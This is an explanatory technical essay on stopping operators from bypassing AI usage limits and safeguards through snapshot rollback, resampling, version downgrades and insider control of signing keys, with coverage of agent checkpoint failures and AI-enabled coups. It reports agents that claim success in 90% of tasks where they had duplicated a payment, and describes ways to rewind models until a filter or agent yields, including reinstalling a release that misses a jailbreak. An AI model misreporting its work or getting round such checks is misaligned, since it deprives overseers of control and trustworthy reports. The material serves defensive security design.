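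An enclave could ease this conflict. A count of flags reveals little about what anyone asked. Even grouped requests could stay sealed inside the customer's systems, with the enclave reporting to the developer only that the customer had reached a limit. But even an enclave that stores only a count has to save the text of each request until it finishes the answer, because Memoir and Ariadne rerun that request after a crash. The customer's contract would have to allow this storage.

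### Holding answers back until the count is updated

*Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026) proposes applying a protected count at the point where information leaves the enclave. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft is an individual submission and has no standing as a standard. Das, who gives no self-description beyond independent inventor, filed a patent disclosure in connection with it (IETF, 2026).

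The proposal has four steps:

1. The model computes a result, and the system holds it inside the protected area.
2. The system checks who will receive the result, what kind of information it contains, and how much of the allowance is left.
3. It reserves part of the allowance in a record that the operator can't roll back.
4. A gate at the exit verifies the reservation and releases the result.

In Das's example, a business partner is allowed 100 answers that include the model's detailed probabilities. After the hundredth, the partner restores a snapshot from when the ordinary software had counted only 20. The protected record still shows 100, so the gate releases nothing more. If two requests arrive when one answer is left, only one of them can reserve it.

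The draft covers information that could help someone copy a model and does not restrict ordinary answers. A developer could use the same steps to limit harmful answers, but would have to change their order. In the draft, the system reserves the allowance only after the model has computed the result. Kirschte and colleagues found the same weakness in ElephantDP. They solved it by limiting the computation instead of the release, which is also safer for a language model.

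Das's draft lets the system reserve a larger allowance with one write to permanent memory and count it down in protected memory, so it doesn't need a permanent write for every word or even every answer. If one write covered 1,000 requests, a server handling ten requests a second would write once every 100 seconds. The SGX counter that would wear out in 29 hours with one write per request would then last more than three years.

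A crash can leave it unclear how much of a batch the system has used. Das requires that the system never restore allowance that may have been used, but leaves the recovery rule to each design. For a limit of 20 flags, the enclave could mark five as used before it starts work and restore any unused ones when it shuts down properly. After a crash, all five would stay marked as used. The operator would gain no tries by cutting the power, and an honest company would lose at most five flags per crash. This extension is an inference from the draft, and it works only if the operator can't replay the enclave's memory while it is running.

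Das acknowledges several other weaknesses. The decision about which results need protection has to be made inside the protected area, because an attacker who controls ordinary software could otherwise label a protected result as ordinary and avoid the gate. Customers who share an allowance can lock one another out by using it up, so Das recommends separate allowances. The design does not protect against someone who has broken into the hardware that enforces it. Das has tested only a small program with a local database, and the draft gives no measurements of how much the scheme would slow down a real AI service.

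## What changes when the model acts through tools?

Nobody can take back a harmful answer once an operator has read it, but an action takes effect only if another system carries it out. A payment, for example, needs a bank to accept it. Restoring an old copy of the model doesn't change the bank's records, so the restored model may pay the same bill twice, but the bank also has a chance to refuse the second payment.

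Developers call a language model an agent when it acts by sending requests to other programs, known as tools. The software around the agent usually saves checkpoints, snapshots of its progress, so that a long task can resume after a crash. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) also lets developers undo a request and everything after it. According to ADK's *Rewind sessions for agents*, the model then "effectively forgets" the undone requests, although they stay in a log. Developers are responsible for restoring any outside systems.

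### Why a restored agent pays twice

Payment companies already protect against accidental repeats. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes the usual method, in which the customer's program attaches a random identifier, called an idempotency key, to each request. If the connection fails and the program resends the request with the same key, Stripe does not repeat a payment that has gone through. If the program reuses the key with different details, such as a new amount, Stripe returns an error.

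This works only if the program reuses the key, and a restored agent often doesn't. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that a user has told to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a key for the request, and the bank pays. The agent then asks a service that Bob controls to confirm receipt, and the service's malformed reply crashes the agent. The software restores the checkpoint from before the payment. The agent writes the request again with a new key, so the bank treats it as a new payment, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

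The identifier changes because the agent generates it as text, and that text can differ between runs, including when a forced crash causes a rerun. A fixed seed would not prevent this if the time or a tool's reply had changed since the first run.

Zheng and colleagues call this failure Action Replay. They tested it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the open model Qwen3-32B and connected to a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten runs without one.

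The other class of failure, Authority Resurrection, involves permissions meant to work only once. For example, an employee has the agent obtain a manager's approval to delete one customer's data, and the agent deletes the data. The employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval and tells it to delete a different customer's data. Both attempts to reuse an approval succeeded when the server checked only the approval's signature, but the server refused every reuse when it kept a list of used approvals.

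That list also has to remain intact when the system is restored from a snapshot. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys, in which a single-use token reappeared after such a restore.

ACRFence, their proposed remedy, sits between the agent and its tools and records every irreversible action. After a restore, a separate language model compares each new request with the record, and ACRFence responds in one of three ways:

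- If only details such as the identifier or the time have changed, it returns the recorded result without acting again.
- If the request has a different purpose, such as paying someone else, it blocks the request until someone explicitly starts a new branch.
- If the request reuses a spent approval, it warns the agent before the request goes out.

Zheng and colleagues have not yet built ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes or be fooled by an attacker. The record would also need protection from the operator, who could otherwise restore an old copy of it along with the agent.

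### Checking before paying again

An agent could check the bank's list of payments before sending another. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well this works in 25,930 simulated tasks with nine models, using failed connections instead of restores. When an action had succeeded but the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models repeated it in only 0.5% of cases, because they checked first. When the original request was still on its way, they repeated the action in 56% of cases. The check found nothing, so the agent sent a second request, and then both took effect.

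Li proved that a restored agent cannot avoid paying twice just by checking whether its first payment went through, unless it knows the longest time a request can take. An operator who controls the network could cause a double payment on purpose by holding back the first payment, restoring the agent, letting it check and pay again, and then releasing the first payment.

Idempotency keys worked much better. When every service accepted them, the share of tasks with a duplicated action fell from 28% to 4%. The agent reused the original key in 432 retries of delayed requests, none of which caused duplicates, and made up a new key in two others, both of which did. The agents were also bad at reporting their own mistakes, and claimed success in 90% of the tasks in which they had duplicated an action.

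A restored agent no longer has the key it used, so ordinary software should compute the key rather than the agent. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes tools whose developers choose which parts of a request determine the key. If the key depends only on the invoice number, for example, the agent can reword everything else and still get the same key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes computing the key from the request's full content and the approximate time. This is riskier after a restore, because a small change in wording or a long enough delay produces a new key.

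### A correct restore can still be unsafe

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) examined how 12 agent systems save and restore checkpoints. Some systems, such as LangGraph and CrewAI, restore the agent's own progress. Hermes and Cline restore mainly the project's files, and E2B restores a whole virtual machine, but none of these systems undoes the agent's effects on the outside world.

Wu and colleagues define execution continuity as the requirement that, after a restore, the approvals, test results, assumptions and past actions an agent relies on still fit together as they would in an uninterrupted run. Suppose an agent removes malware from a program, scans the program and records that it is clean. If a restore brings back the infected files but keeps the later scan result, the agent may release the malware as safe, even though the files and the scan result are both genuine.

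The researchers identified five ways a restore can break this property. They ran 347 tasks from two public test sets on each of five systems, for a total of 1,735 runs, and restored one randomly chosen checkpoint in each run.

| Failure | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint leaves out part of the agent's state | The agent's note that it has checked a file returns, but the file reverts to an unchecked version | 67.2% |
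| The restored parts come from different moments | A passing test result returns with the code from before the fix | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | A list of recipients still includes someone who has left the company | 11.4% |
| A random step turns out differently | A randomised test that found a fault misses it the second time | 67.7% |
| The restore erases the record of an outside action | The agent pays the same bill again | 2.3% |

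These figures count hazards rather than successful attacks. For example, a run counted under the fourth failure if repeating a step gave a different result that could affect the task. But when the researchers picked 30 of the failures and tried to exploit them by planting malicious instructions in the agent's task, all 30 attacks worked. The 2.3% figure is probably too low for an agent that pays bills, because most of the test tasks involved only local files or simulated environments.

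Saving more state solves only part of the problem. E2B had neither of the first two failures in the table, but it still had the other three.

Changing whether the agent acts or saves first doesn't solve the problem either. Wu and colleagues tested 96 tasks that involved a payment, a message or a change to a resource, with a crash between the action and the checkpoint. When the agent acted first, 90 tasks went wrong, typically because it repeated the action. When it saved first, 93 went wrong, typically because it skipped the action. The same problem arises when an enclave has to update both a counter and a file. For actions on outside systems, the researchers recommend support from those systems, such as idempotency keys or a lasting record of what has happened.

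### What a hostile operator would add

An ordinary crash, or an attacker like Bob who controls a single tool, can cause most of these failures even when the operator isn't hostile. Wu and colleagues assume that nobody tampers with the checkpoints.

An operator could restore the agent at the most useful moment, as often as it liked, and start several copies from one checkpoint. It could also edit any checkpoint that an enclave had not sealed. Most simply, if the operator could read the disk that held the agent's passwords, it could log in to the bank and make the payment without the agent. The rest of this section therefore assumes that the agent and its passwords are inside an enclave.

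### One approval, one payment

Suppose a company's finance director approves one $500 payment to a supplier. The company's agent runs in an enclave on a rented server, and an administrator at the hosting company is colluding with the supplier. The administrator saves a snapshot after the approval, lets the agent pay, and then restores the snapshot. The agent again holds an approval that appears unused.

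If the payment service checks only the director's signature, it pays again. The service can prevent this with a counter. Suppose the director signs an approval for the company's next payment, number 7. The service pays and moves its counter to 8, so it refuses the approval for payment 7 when the restored agent presents it. Wallets on Ethereum and similar blockchains have such a counter, which Circle describes as starting at 0 and rising by one with each successful transaction.

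The service can also keep a list of used numbers. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for USDC, Circle's digital dollar. The payer's software puts a number of its choice in each signed payment, and the program that manages USDC checks that the number hasn't been used before. This suits a company that runs several agents, because the agents don't have to take turns. The blockchain Aptos offers single-use numbers for this reason, according to its *AIP-123*.

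With either method, the director's signed approval has to include the number. If the agent could choose the number, the restored agent could write a new request with an unused one.

| What the service checks | The restored agent repeats its request exactly | The restored agent writes a new request |
|---|---|---|
| The signature only | Pays again | Pays again |
| A number that the agent chooses | Refuses | Pays again |
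| A number that the director has signed | Refuses | Refuses |

The director's software could compute the number by hashing the supplier's name, the amount and the invoice number. If the director then approved the same invoice twice by mistake, both approvals would contain the same number, and the service would pay only once. You et al. tested a related benefit. With random numbers, someone could pass off a payment for one order as payment for another at the same price. All 300 attempts to do this failed when the numbers were computed from the terms.

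The service also has to remember used numbers until the approvals expire. Stripe may delete keys after 24 hours, and then treats a reused key as new. If the approval were still valid, the administrator could wait a day and reuse the key. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing each number for as long as an approval can stay valid. In simulations with 10,000 payments a second, each check took about 3.8 milliseconds.

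Lan and colleagues designed this check for Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which lets users authorise agents through signed documents called mandates. At the time, AP2 did not require services to reject a mandate that had already been used. Google added defences against replay in April 2026. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) lists as one of the protocol's security requirements that a mandate for a specific purchase can authorise only one execution.

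The protection is less clear when the user is away. The agent then holds an open mandate, which lets it sign purchases itself within set limits. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids the agent from presenting another open mandate unless the previous one was rejected. An agent restored to an earlier state may have no record of presenting the previous one, so this rule cannot protect against a rewind unless the services that receive the mandates also keep a record.

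### When the service keeps no such record

Many services accept any number of requests from a program with valid credentials. *TEE-enabled Social Games*, by Sun, MacArthur and colleagues, describes a livestreamed magic show in which volunteers let an enclave post from their X accounts. The show needed one post from each account, but the permission X offered allowed unlimited posts. The engineers used a program on the Arbitrum blockchain as a monotonic counter so that the enclave could use each volunteer's permission only once.

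This is weaker than a check by the service itself, because X would have accepted a second post. The limit therefore depended on the enclave seeing the current record. The enclave got its blockchain data from a single provider, and the engineers warned that false data could disrupt the limit. They also noted that the limit relied on Arbitrum not reversing its records.

### TEE_HEE, an agent with its own passwords

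TEE_HEE, an early example of an agent with sealed passwords, went live on X on October 29, 2024, according to Phala, whose software it used. Nous Research and engineers from Teleport and Flashbots built it to show that no human was writing its posts. They gave the enclave the passwords to an email account and an X account. The enclave replaced both with new passwords it generated, removed linked phone numbers and apps, and logged out every other session. Attestation let outsiders check which program was running. After seven days, the enclave would release the passwords to the makers so they could recover the account.

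During those seven days, the makers could not post as TEE_HEE, but they could stop it by switching off the machine. The language model ran outside the enclave. The agent sent its prompts to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, and Nous Research acknowledged that it was trusting OpenRouter to run the model faithfully. Anyone who controlled the model could have generated several replies and returned the one they preferred, without the enclave being able to detect it.

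Nous Research's description of TEE_HEE does not discuss rollback. If the makers had restarted the agent from an old state, its earlier posts would have stayed on X, and followers might have noticed it repeating itself. But followers could not have seen posts that the agent had considered but decided not to send.

### Attempts that never reach the service

An outside service also can't detect the rejected attempts, because it receives only the actions that an agent decides to take. Suppose the company lets its agent pay small invoices without asking the director. The dishonest administrator sends it a fake invoice, which the agent would reject 999 times out of 1,000. After each rejection, the administrator restores the agent and tries again with slightly different wording. Over a thousand tries, the agent will probably pay at least once. The bank receives nothing until the agent accepts the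 invoice, and then receives a single valid request with an unused number.

Wu and colleagues call this retry amplification and found no general mechanism for limiting repeated restores in the agent systems they reviewed. Making the agent fetch a number from the bank before it reads the invoice would not help, because a rejection leaves the number unused. The administrator can then restore the agent to the moment after it fetched the number and try again. To limit retries, the enclave would have to register each attempt, including the text of the invoice, before the model runs, as it would for an ordinary answer.

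The bank can still limit the damage. If it allows the agent ten payments a month of at most $500 each, the administrator can steal at most $5,000 a month, no matter how often they rewind the agent. The bank has to count the payments itself, because rewinding the agent would erase the agent's own count. Unlike a limit on attempts, this limit works even if the agent is easy to fool.

Some tools only look up information. Once the agent has read a customer's record, the administrator can't undo that, but the database can keep a count of the agent's queries on the database's own machine and stop returning results after a set number, even if the agent has no memory of the earlier queries.

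## Who can still reset the counter?

A counter restrains only people who can't replace the program that checks it. In the three-flag example, the company can't replace that program, because the developer's key server wouldn't release the weights to a different one. But the developer's staff can approve a program that ignores the count, and other parties have similar powers.

| Who | What they control | How they could remove the limit |
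|---|---|---|
| The developer's release staff | The key that signs new releases | Sign a release that never locks |
| The key server's administrators | The list of programs that may receive the weights | Add a program that has no limit |
| The cloud host | Settings that the enclave loads when it starts | Use them to load other code, if the attestation doesn't cover them |
| The chip maker | The keys that certify genuine processors | Certify a false attestation |

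Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) gives an example of the host's route. The security firm audited the enclaves that run Meta's AI features for WhatsApp messages. The hardware took the enclave's fingerprint before the enclave loaded a file of settings, so an insider at Meta could have used a setting to load malicious code while the attestation stayed valid. The fingerprint also left out the tables that describe the machine's hardware, which a host could have used to add a fake device with access to the enclave's memory. If used against the three-flag model, such a device could set the count to zero. Meta fixed both flaws before launch.

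The chip maker's power is harder to remove. Anyone who can certify keys as the manufacturer can produce valid attestations for any program without having the chip, as Gloria Z points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post written for a Machine Intelligence Research Institute fellowship.

### Limits that bind their own maker

Some companies have given up the power to change their own attempt limits. Willden (2018), in *Insider Attack Resistance*, explains why Google did this for its Pixel 2. Google has to keep a key for signing firmware, and an attacker can trick or coerce the people with access to it. The phone's security module, which limits how fast anyone can try passwords, therefore accepts new firmware only after someone enters the user's password, even if Google has signed the firmware. Forcing an update without the password, for example to refurbish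 a returned phone, erases the secrets needed to decrypt the user's data. Vice reports that Google can't modify the Pixel 3's firmware to help the FBI guess a passcode.

Apple went further with its service for recovering saved passwords. According to Apple's *Escrow security for iCloud Keychain*, the service's security modules destroy a user's record after ten failed attempts. The modules' firmware enforces this limit, and the cards that allowed administrators to change the firmware no longer exist. If anyone tries to alter the firmware, the modules delete their private key, and the affected users have to enrol again.

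Erasing a secret works only if the insider can't get it elsewhere. A developer usually has other copies of its weights, so an insider could load them again after a forced update. Erasing the count would be even worse if the new program then started from zero, so the model would have to stay locked whenever the count is missing.

### Bringing back an older release

An operator may not need a new program if it can reinstall an old one that is weak enough, which is called a version rollback. Suppose the developer's first release has a filter that misses a well-known jailbreak, and the second release fixes it. The operator reinstalls the first release, which still carries the developer's genuine signature.

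Blocking every older release would prevent this, but the company would then be unable to go back if an update turned out to be faulty. Storing a list of banned releases in the program is not enough. *Design for Recovery*, a book chapter by Joyner, McCune and other Google engineers, warns that an attacker can go back one release at a time, as long as each release permits the one before it, until a vulnerable one is running.

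They recommend giving each release two numbers. The security version goes up only when a release includes an important security fix. The minimum version is the lowest security version that the developer still accepts. The machine also stores a floor, outside the release itself, and follows two rules:

- It installs a release only if the release's security version is at least as high as the floor.
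- When a release starts, the machine raises the floor to that release's minimum version, if that is higher.

The table applies these rules to the filter.

| Release | Filter | Security version | Minimum version | Floor once it has run | Earlier releases the company can return to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misses the jailbreak | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 2 | Fixed | 2 | 1 | 1 | Release 1 |
| 3 | Fixed | 2 | 2 | 2 | Release 2 |

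Release 2 doesn't raise the floor, because a security fix can contain bugs. Release 3 makes the fix compulsory once it has proved stable. Firmware developers use similar methods. Trusted Firmware-M's *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot* recommends keeping the security counter separate from the ordinary version number, so that some downgrades remain possible. MITRE's *MID-030* recommends blocking older firmware once the new version is known to work.

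The company can still go back to the weak filter until it installs release 3, which it might never do. The developer's key server could stop sending the weights to release 1, but an enclave that has saved the decryption key might not need the server. Releases can also expire. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes how an enclave can enforce expiry without trusting the host's clock. The enclave gets the time from an authenticated time service when it starts, then keeps time with a counter in AMD's processor that the host can't influence. Such a clock could also enforce a daily limit on flags.

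Processor firmware also needs a minimum version. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp trusted whatever patch level the firmware reported, so compromised old firmware could have passed as new. WhatsApp now reads the level from an AMD-signed certificate, but this would not help on the EPYC Milan processors from which Shen and Qin extracted the secret seed.

Joyner and colleagues describe an attacker who steals a signing key and signs a release with the highest possible minimum version. Once a machine has run that release, it rejects every normal update. To recover, the developer has to revoke the key and sign a release containing special code that lowers the minimum version. Joyner and colleagues advise withdrawing any release with this code as soon as it has lowered the minimum, since an attacker could use it too.

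### Handing the count to a new release

Upgrades are another problem, because a new release has a different fingerprint and can't open the old one's sealed file. If the new release starts its count at zero, every upgrade gives the company three new tries. If the old release exports its count but keeps running, the company has two working copies.

Memoir has an upgrade procedure that avoids both outcomes. The old program contains the developer's public key, and the developer signs a hash of the new program. As Parno and colleagues describe it, the upgrade then takes three steps:

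1. The operator starts the new program, which creates its own key pair.
2. The old program checks the new one's attestation and the developer's signature.
3. The old program retires permanently and outputs its state, encrypted so that only the new program can read it.

The last step of the upgrade is a single request in Memoir's history. If the machine crashes halfway, the old program can only repeat the same handover, so the operator can't lose the state or keep using the old program. A model with two flags before the upgrade would still have both afterward.

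The old program will pass its state to any program the developer has signed, including one that then sets the count to zero. Whoever controls the signing key can therefore still reset the counter.

Google handled upgrades differently on the Pixel 2, where updating the password-checking app wipes its secrets. According to *Insider Attack Resistance in the Android Ecosystem* (2019), Google installs a new app alongside the old one, and each secret moves to the new one when someone next uses that secret.

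### Rolling back with permission

Administrators often have good reasons to restore an earlier state: an update may crash, a wrong setting may stop the service, or a fault may corrupt the data. Joyner and colleagues write that an organisation's own changes cause a large share of the production problems that need human attention, and that the usual first response is to undo those changes. Memoir, Ariadne and Nimble cannot distinguish such a repair from an attack.

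*It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) presents REBOUND, a system that allows authorised rollbacks and records them. The paper explains that adding a list of approved snapshots to an existing system isn't enough. If the list is on ordinary storage, an attacker can show the administrator an old copy with its matching seal. The administrator may then choose a release that the developer has since banned.

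REBOUND prevents this by sending every change through a reference monitor, a small isolated program that keeps three records:

- every version of each protected file
- the snapshots that administrators have created
- a log of who changed what, and why

The monitor computes a hash of each record, H_V, H_S and H_L, and combines them:

R = Hash(H_V ‖ H_S ‖ H_L)

It then seals R with the current value of a monotonic counter. An attacker who supplies an old version of any record produces the wrong R.

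REBOUND rolls back to an old release by issuing its contents as a new version. If release A is version 10 and release B is version 11, the monitor returns to A by creating version 12 with A's contents and a note that they came from version 10. The counter never goes down, and the log records the rollback. To ban a release, an administrator adds a permanent marker called a tombstone, and the monitor will not restore any release that has one. After a crash, REBOUND increases the counter twice, as Ariadne does.

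Burke and colleagues tested REBOUND on software builds in AMD's protected virtual machines. REBOUND added less than a second to two small builds and about 10 seconds to a 220-second build of the SQLite database. Rollbacks took about 20 seconds, less than one of which was due to REBOUND. After 100 releases, each file took 0.5 to 1 second to update, compared with about 40 milliseconds in Nimble. That is fast enough for an occasional release but too slow to record every request to a busy language model. Burke and colleagues attribute much of the delay to the software library they used.

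REBOUND can restore selected files and leave others alone. For the three-flag model, a developer could exclude the flag count from every snapshot while still letting administrators restore the filter, the settings and the weights. This use is an inference, since Burke and colleagues did not test a language model.

An authorised administrator can still misuse REBOUND. The log exposes a harmful rollback but doesn't stop it. Burke and colleagues suggest requiring two of three people to approve destructive commands, but leave this to future work.

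### What outsiders can verify

Users of someone else's AI agent usually can't tell whether its owner runs the filter that it advertises. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system that lets them check:

1. The enclave loads a public program that contains the filter, and the hardware records the program's fingerprint.
2. The program loads the owner's private agent, which the fingerprint doesn't cover, and applies the filter to it.
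3. For each answer, the hardware signs a statement that contains the fingerprint and a hash of the request and answer.
4. The user computes the expected fingerprint from the published code and compares the two.

In tests, this check caught all 10 changes to the filter's code, all 100 altered attestations and all 100 altered answers. Running inside the enclave made filtering and answering 25% to 38% slower, and each attestation added about 100 milliseconds. The tests used Amazon's Nitro enclaves, where Amazon both hosts the machine and signs the attestation, so users must trust a single company for both.

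The proof shows that a particular filter ran but doesn't measure how well it works. One filter in the experiments, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. Because the filter has to be public, a dishonest owner can study it and look for ways around it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the result as proof of safety. In their tests, Llama Guard ran on an outside service, so users also had to trust that service to run the right model.

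As with EigenAI, the proof covers only the answer the owner passes on, so it doesn't reveal resampling. To expose discarded answers, the signed statement would also have to include the request's position in a ledger that the owner can't roll back.

### When the operator is the developer's own leadership

The people who run the company that makes the model are the hardest to restrain. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that a small group could seize power, even in an established democracy, by using AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as cyber offence and strategic planning. Forethought considers senior executives the most serious insider threat because they may have, or demand, permission to use a model without safeguards. They could also have future models trained to be secretly loyal to them.

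Such executives could order a version with no limit, so restraining them means controlling who can decrypt the weights and approve releases. Forethought recommends requiring several people to approve access to unguarded models, dividing development between teams, and giving outside auditors deep access.

Splitting the signing key works well against a single dishonest employee. Suppose three people each hold a key, and each has an independent 5% chance of being willing to sign a harmful release. If one signature is enough, the chance that a harmful release could be approved is about 14%. If two are required, the chance falls to 0.7%. But an executive who can pressure all three may get every signature at once. The rule therefore has to require a signature from someone outside the company, which a two-of-three rule does not do if two of the holders are employees.

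Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a system the company uses to stop employees from acting alone. A second engineer reviews each change, an isolated build system signs a record of the source code it used, and a check at launch denies credentials to programs that don't meet the rules. The system also helps prevent honest mistakes. Google makes exceptions for some work that is hard to review in advance, including iterative machine-learning development, and uses other controls there. Much of an AI company's most sensitive work would fall into that category.

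Public logs make secret releases harder. Before a WhatsApp user's phone sends anything to Meta's enclave, it checks that the enclave's code appears in a log run by another company, currently Cloudflare. The log covers model weights as well as programs. Meta can't quietly give one person a special version, because the phone would reject a version missing from the log. However, a log entry is only useful if outsiders can find out what the program does. Trail of Bits found that rebuilding Meta's enclave software exactly from its source was still difficult for outsiders.

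A log also needs someone to refuse releases that are not listed in it. WhatsApp users' phones do this automatically, but executives using a model inside their own company have no reason to. An outside party could enforce the check by holding part of the key needed to decrypt the weights, but only if no other usable copy existed. Even then, Gloria Z notes, an attestation covers one virtual machine, and the same computer could run a second, unmonitored one.

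Outside auditors can find flaws a developer has missed. Trail of Bits found 28 in Meta's system, eight of them serious. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed. But an audit covers only the version the auditors saw. Forethought suggests storing a hash of the weights in several places as soon as training ends, so that others can detect later changes. The hash wouldn't reveal a secret loyalty added during training, so auditors would also need the training data and code.

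Forethought acknowledges that a determined leader could remove many of these protections. It still expects the protections to help, partly because other powerful people may resist their removal, and partly because some leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose.

### Repairs that can't wait

The main objection to shared authority is that it slows emergency repairs. If each key holder can respond within an hour 90% of the time, there is a 97% chance of reaching at least two of three in that time, but only a 73% chance of reaching all three. An outside signer adds another possible delay, and a hospital whose model has failed may not be able to wait.

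Google lets engineers bypass its launch check in an emergency. They must give a reason, and the system records the code and alerts the central security team and the team that owns the service. This is reasonable for restoring an ordinary service, since the company can undo most changes later. It is much riskier for a model's weights, because an insider needs only one opportunity to copy them.

A developer could instead make the number of approvals depend on the action. One person could shut the model down or return it to an earlier release that is still above the floor. Lowering the floor, resetting a count or sending the weights to a new program would require approval from several people, including an outsider. Most urgent repairs would then need only one person, as long as the previous release still worked.

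The program that keeps the count could be small and rarely need repair, so a developer might make it as hard to change as Apple's security modules. But the filter needs regular updates because people keep finding new jailbreaks, so whoever can update it can still defeat the limit by installing a version that never flags anything.

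## Could cryptography give the guarantee without trusted hardware?

Every protection so far depends on a machine that the company can't fully control, such as an enclave, a counter chip or a server run by the developer. If the developer instead sends the three-flag model as an ordinary file to run on an ordinary computer, the company can copy the file before making its first request. The program can count flags, lock itself or delete itself, but this changes only the running copy. The company can then start the other copy, which still has a count of zero.

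### Why encrypting or obfuscating the program does not help

Encrypting the model file doesn't prevent rewinding or resampling, because the operator needs the key to use the model at all, and with the key it can decrypt every copy.

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it gives the same answers but its code reveals as little as possible about how it works. This could stop the company from finding and editing the count, but a fresh copy's count would still start at zero. *Quantum One-Time Protection of any Randomized Algorithm* (Gunn and Movassagh, 2024) points out that a user can run obfuscated software any number of times.

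Obfuscation could in principle stop an operator from resampling by repeating the same request. The developer could hide a secret key k in the program and have it compute its random numbers from k and the request x. The program C would then return C(x; F_k(x)), where F is a pseudorandom function, so every copy would give the same answer to the same request. *On Best-Possible One-Time Programs* (Gupte, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that this conversion is always possible for ordinary programs. As with a fixed seed in an enclave, the operator could still get a new draw by changing one word of the request.

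The computational overhead of obfuscation is a serious obstacle. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) reviews how quickly obfuscated programs grow. After improvement, one early line of methods turned a logical formula of size s into a program of size proportional to s^5, or around 10^45 for a formula with a billion parts. Later methods produce a program about twice the original size, plus a term that depends on the security level, the input length and the depth of the computation. These results describe how program size grows and don't include measured running times. No one appears to have published an example of an obfuscated language model.

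### One-time programs

*One-Time Programs* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) defines a program that its holder can run on only one input of their choice and that reveals nothing beyond the output. Software alone can't do this, so the paper adds a very simple device called a one-time memory. The device holds two secret keys and a bit that starts at 0 and is in effect a monotonic counter that stops at one. The holder enters 0 or 1 to choose a key. The device checks that its bit is still 0, changes it to 1 and releases the chosen key. After that, it returns only an error.

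Everything else is software that the company may copy freely. The software uses a *garbled circuit*, a method Andrew Yao developed in the 1980s that replaces a program's logic with encrypted tables. Suppose a request has two bits, so there are four possible requests, each with a secret answer. The developer puts keys A0 and A1 in one device and B0 and B1 in another, and encrypts each answer with one key from each device.

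| Request | Keys needed to read the answer | Can the company read it after choosing A1 and B0? |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | A0 and B0 | No, A0 is missing |
| 01 | A0 and B1 | No, both are missing |
| 10 | A1 and B0 | Yes |
| 11 | A1 and B1 | No, B1 is missing |

To send the two-bit request 10, the company enters 1 in the first device and 0 in the second. It can copy the table and its two keys as often as it likes, but the keys unlock only the same answer in every copy.

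A garbled circuit has a small table for each logic gate (a basic operation such as AND), because a single table with a row for every possible request would be far too long for real inputs. Opening a row gives a key for the next gate, and only the last gates give the answer. An input of n bits needs n devices.

Goldwasser and colleagues found a gap in the security argument for this simple version, because the holder can read one device and study the result before choosing the next bit. They closed the gap by adding a random bit to each device, which the device releases along with whichever key the holder chooses. Together these bits mask the program's output, so nobody can read it before using every device.

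For a language model, the developer could fix the random seed when preparing the program. After a crash, the company could rerun the program with the saved keys and get the same answer, so it would gain nothing by forcing a crash.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend the idea to programs that run k times. Such a program limits all requests, not just flagged ones, which would be too strict for a customer who sends many requests. A developer could probably restore the three-flag rule by supplying a chain of one-time programs, each of which outputs the keys that encode the current flag count for the next program. Because each program runs on only one input, the company would get the keys for only one count. The idea of using a chain this way is an inference, and nobody appears to have built one for a language model.

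The program's size makes the scheme impractical. A garbled circuit is as large as the program's longest possible computation, and the company can use it only once. Llama-3-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, does about eight billion multiplications for each token (a piece of text). If each multiplication takes 100 gates and each gate takes 32 bytes, one token needs about 26 terabytes, and a 500-token answer needs about 13 petabytes. The request also uses up one device per bit. The model has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so each token takes 17 bits, and a 100-token request would use up 1,700 devices.

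The devices that the theory requires do not exist, according to *One-Time Programs* (2022), a blog post with the same title as the paper, which describes an attempt to use hardware already in phones and cloud services instead. Goldwasser and colleagues had considered a protected processor with a counter, much like an enclave, but judged it too complex and warned that one leaked key would break it. Their device only has to keep the unread key from leaking and prevent anyone from resetting the bit. That is less to protect than in an enclave, but an on-premises customer could still attack the device physically.

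### Replacing the device with a quantum state

Quantum physics seems to offer a way to avoid trusted hardware. The no-cloning theorem rules out making a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state, and reading a state can change it. A program stored in such a state might therefore stop working after someone reads an answer.

Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila showed in *Quantum one-time programs* (2012) that this fails for deterministic programs, which always give the same answer to the same input. Gupte, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited*, describe the attack:

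1. The attacker runs the program on one input, keeping the whole computation in a quantum state.
2. It measures only the answer. Since only one answer was possible, the measurement changes nothing.
3. It runs the computation backwards, which restores the original program.
4. It repeats these steps with another input.

Gunn and Movassagh call this a rewinding attack. It also works if the answer is only nearly certain. If a measurement gives a particular result with probability 1 − ε, the attacker can afterwards recover a state within √ε of the original. This distance is the most that the probability of any test result can differ between the two states. If ε is one in a million, each run adds an error of at most 0.001, so 100 runs add at most 0.1.

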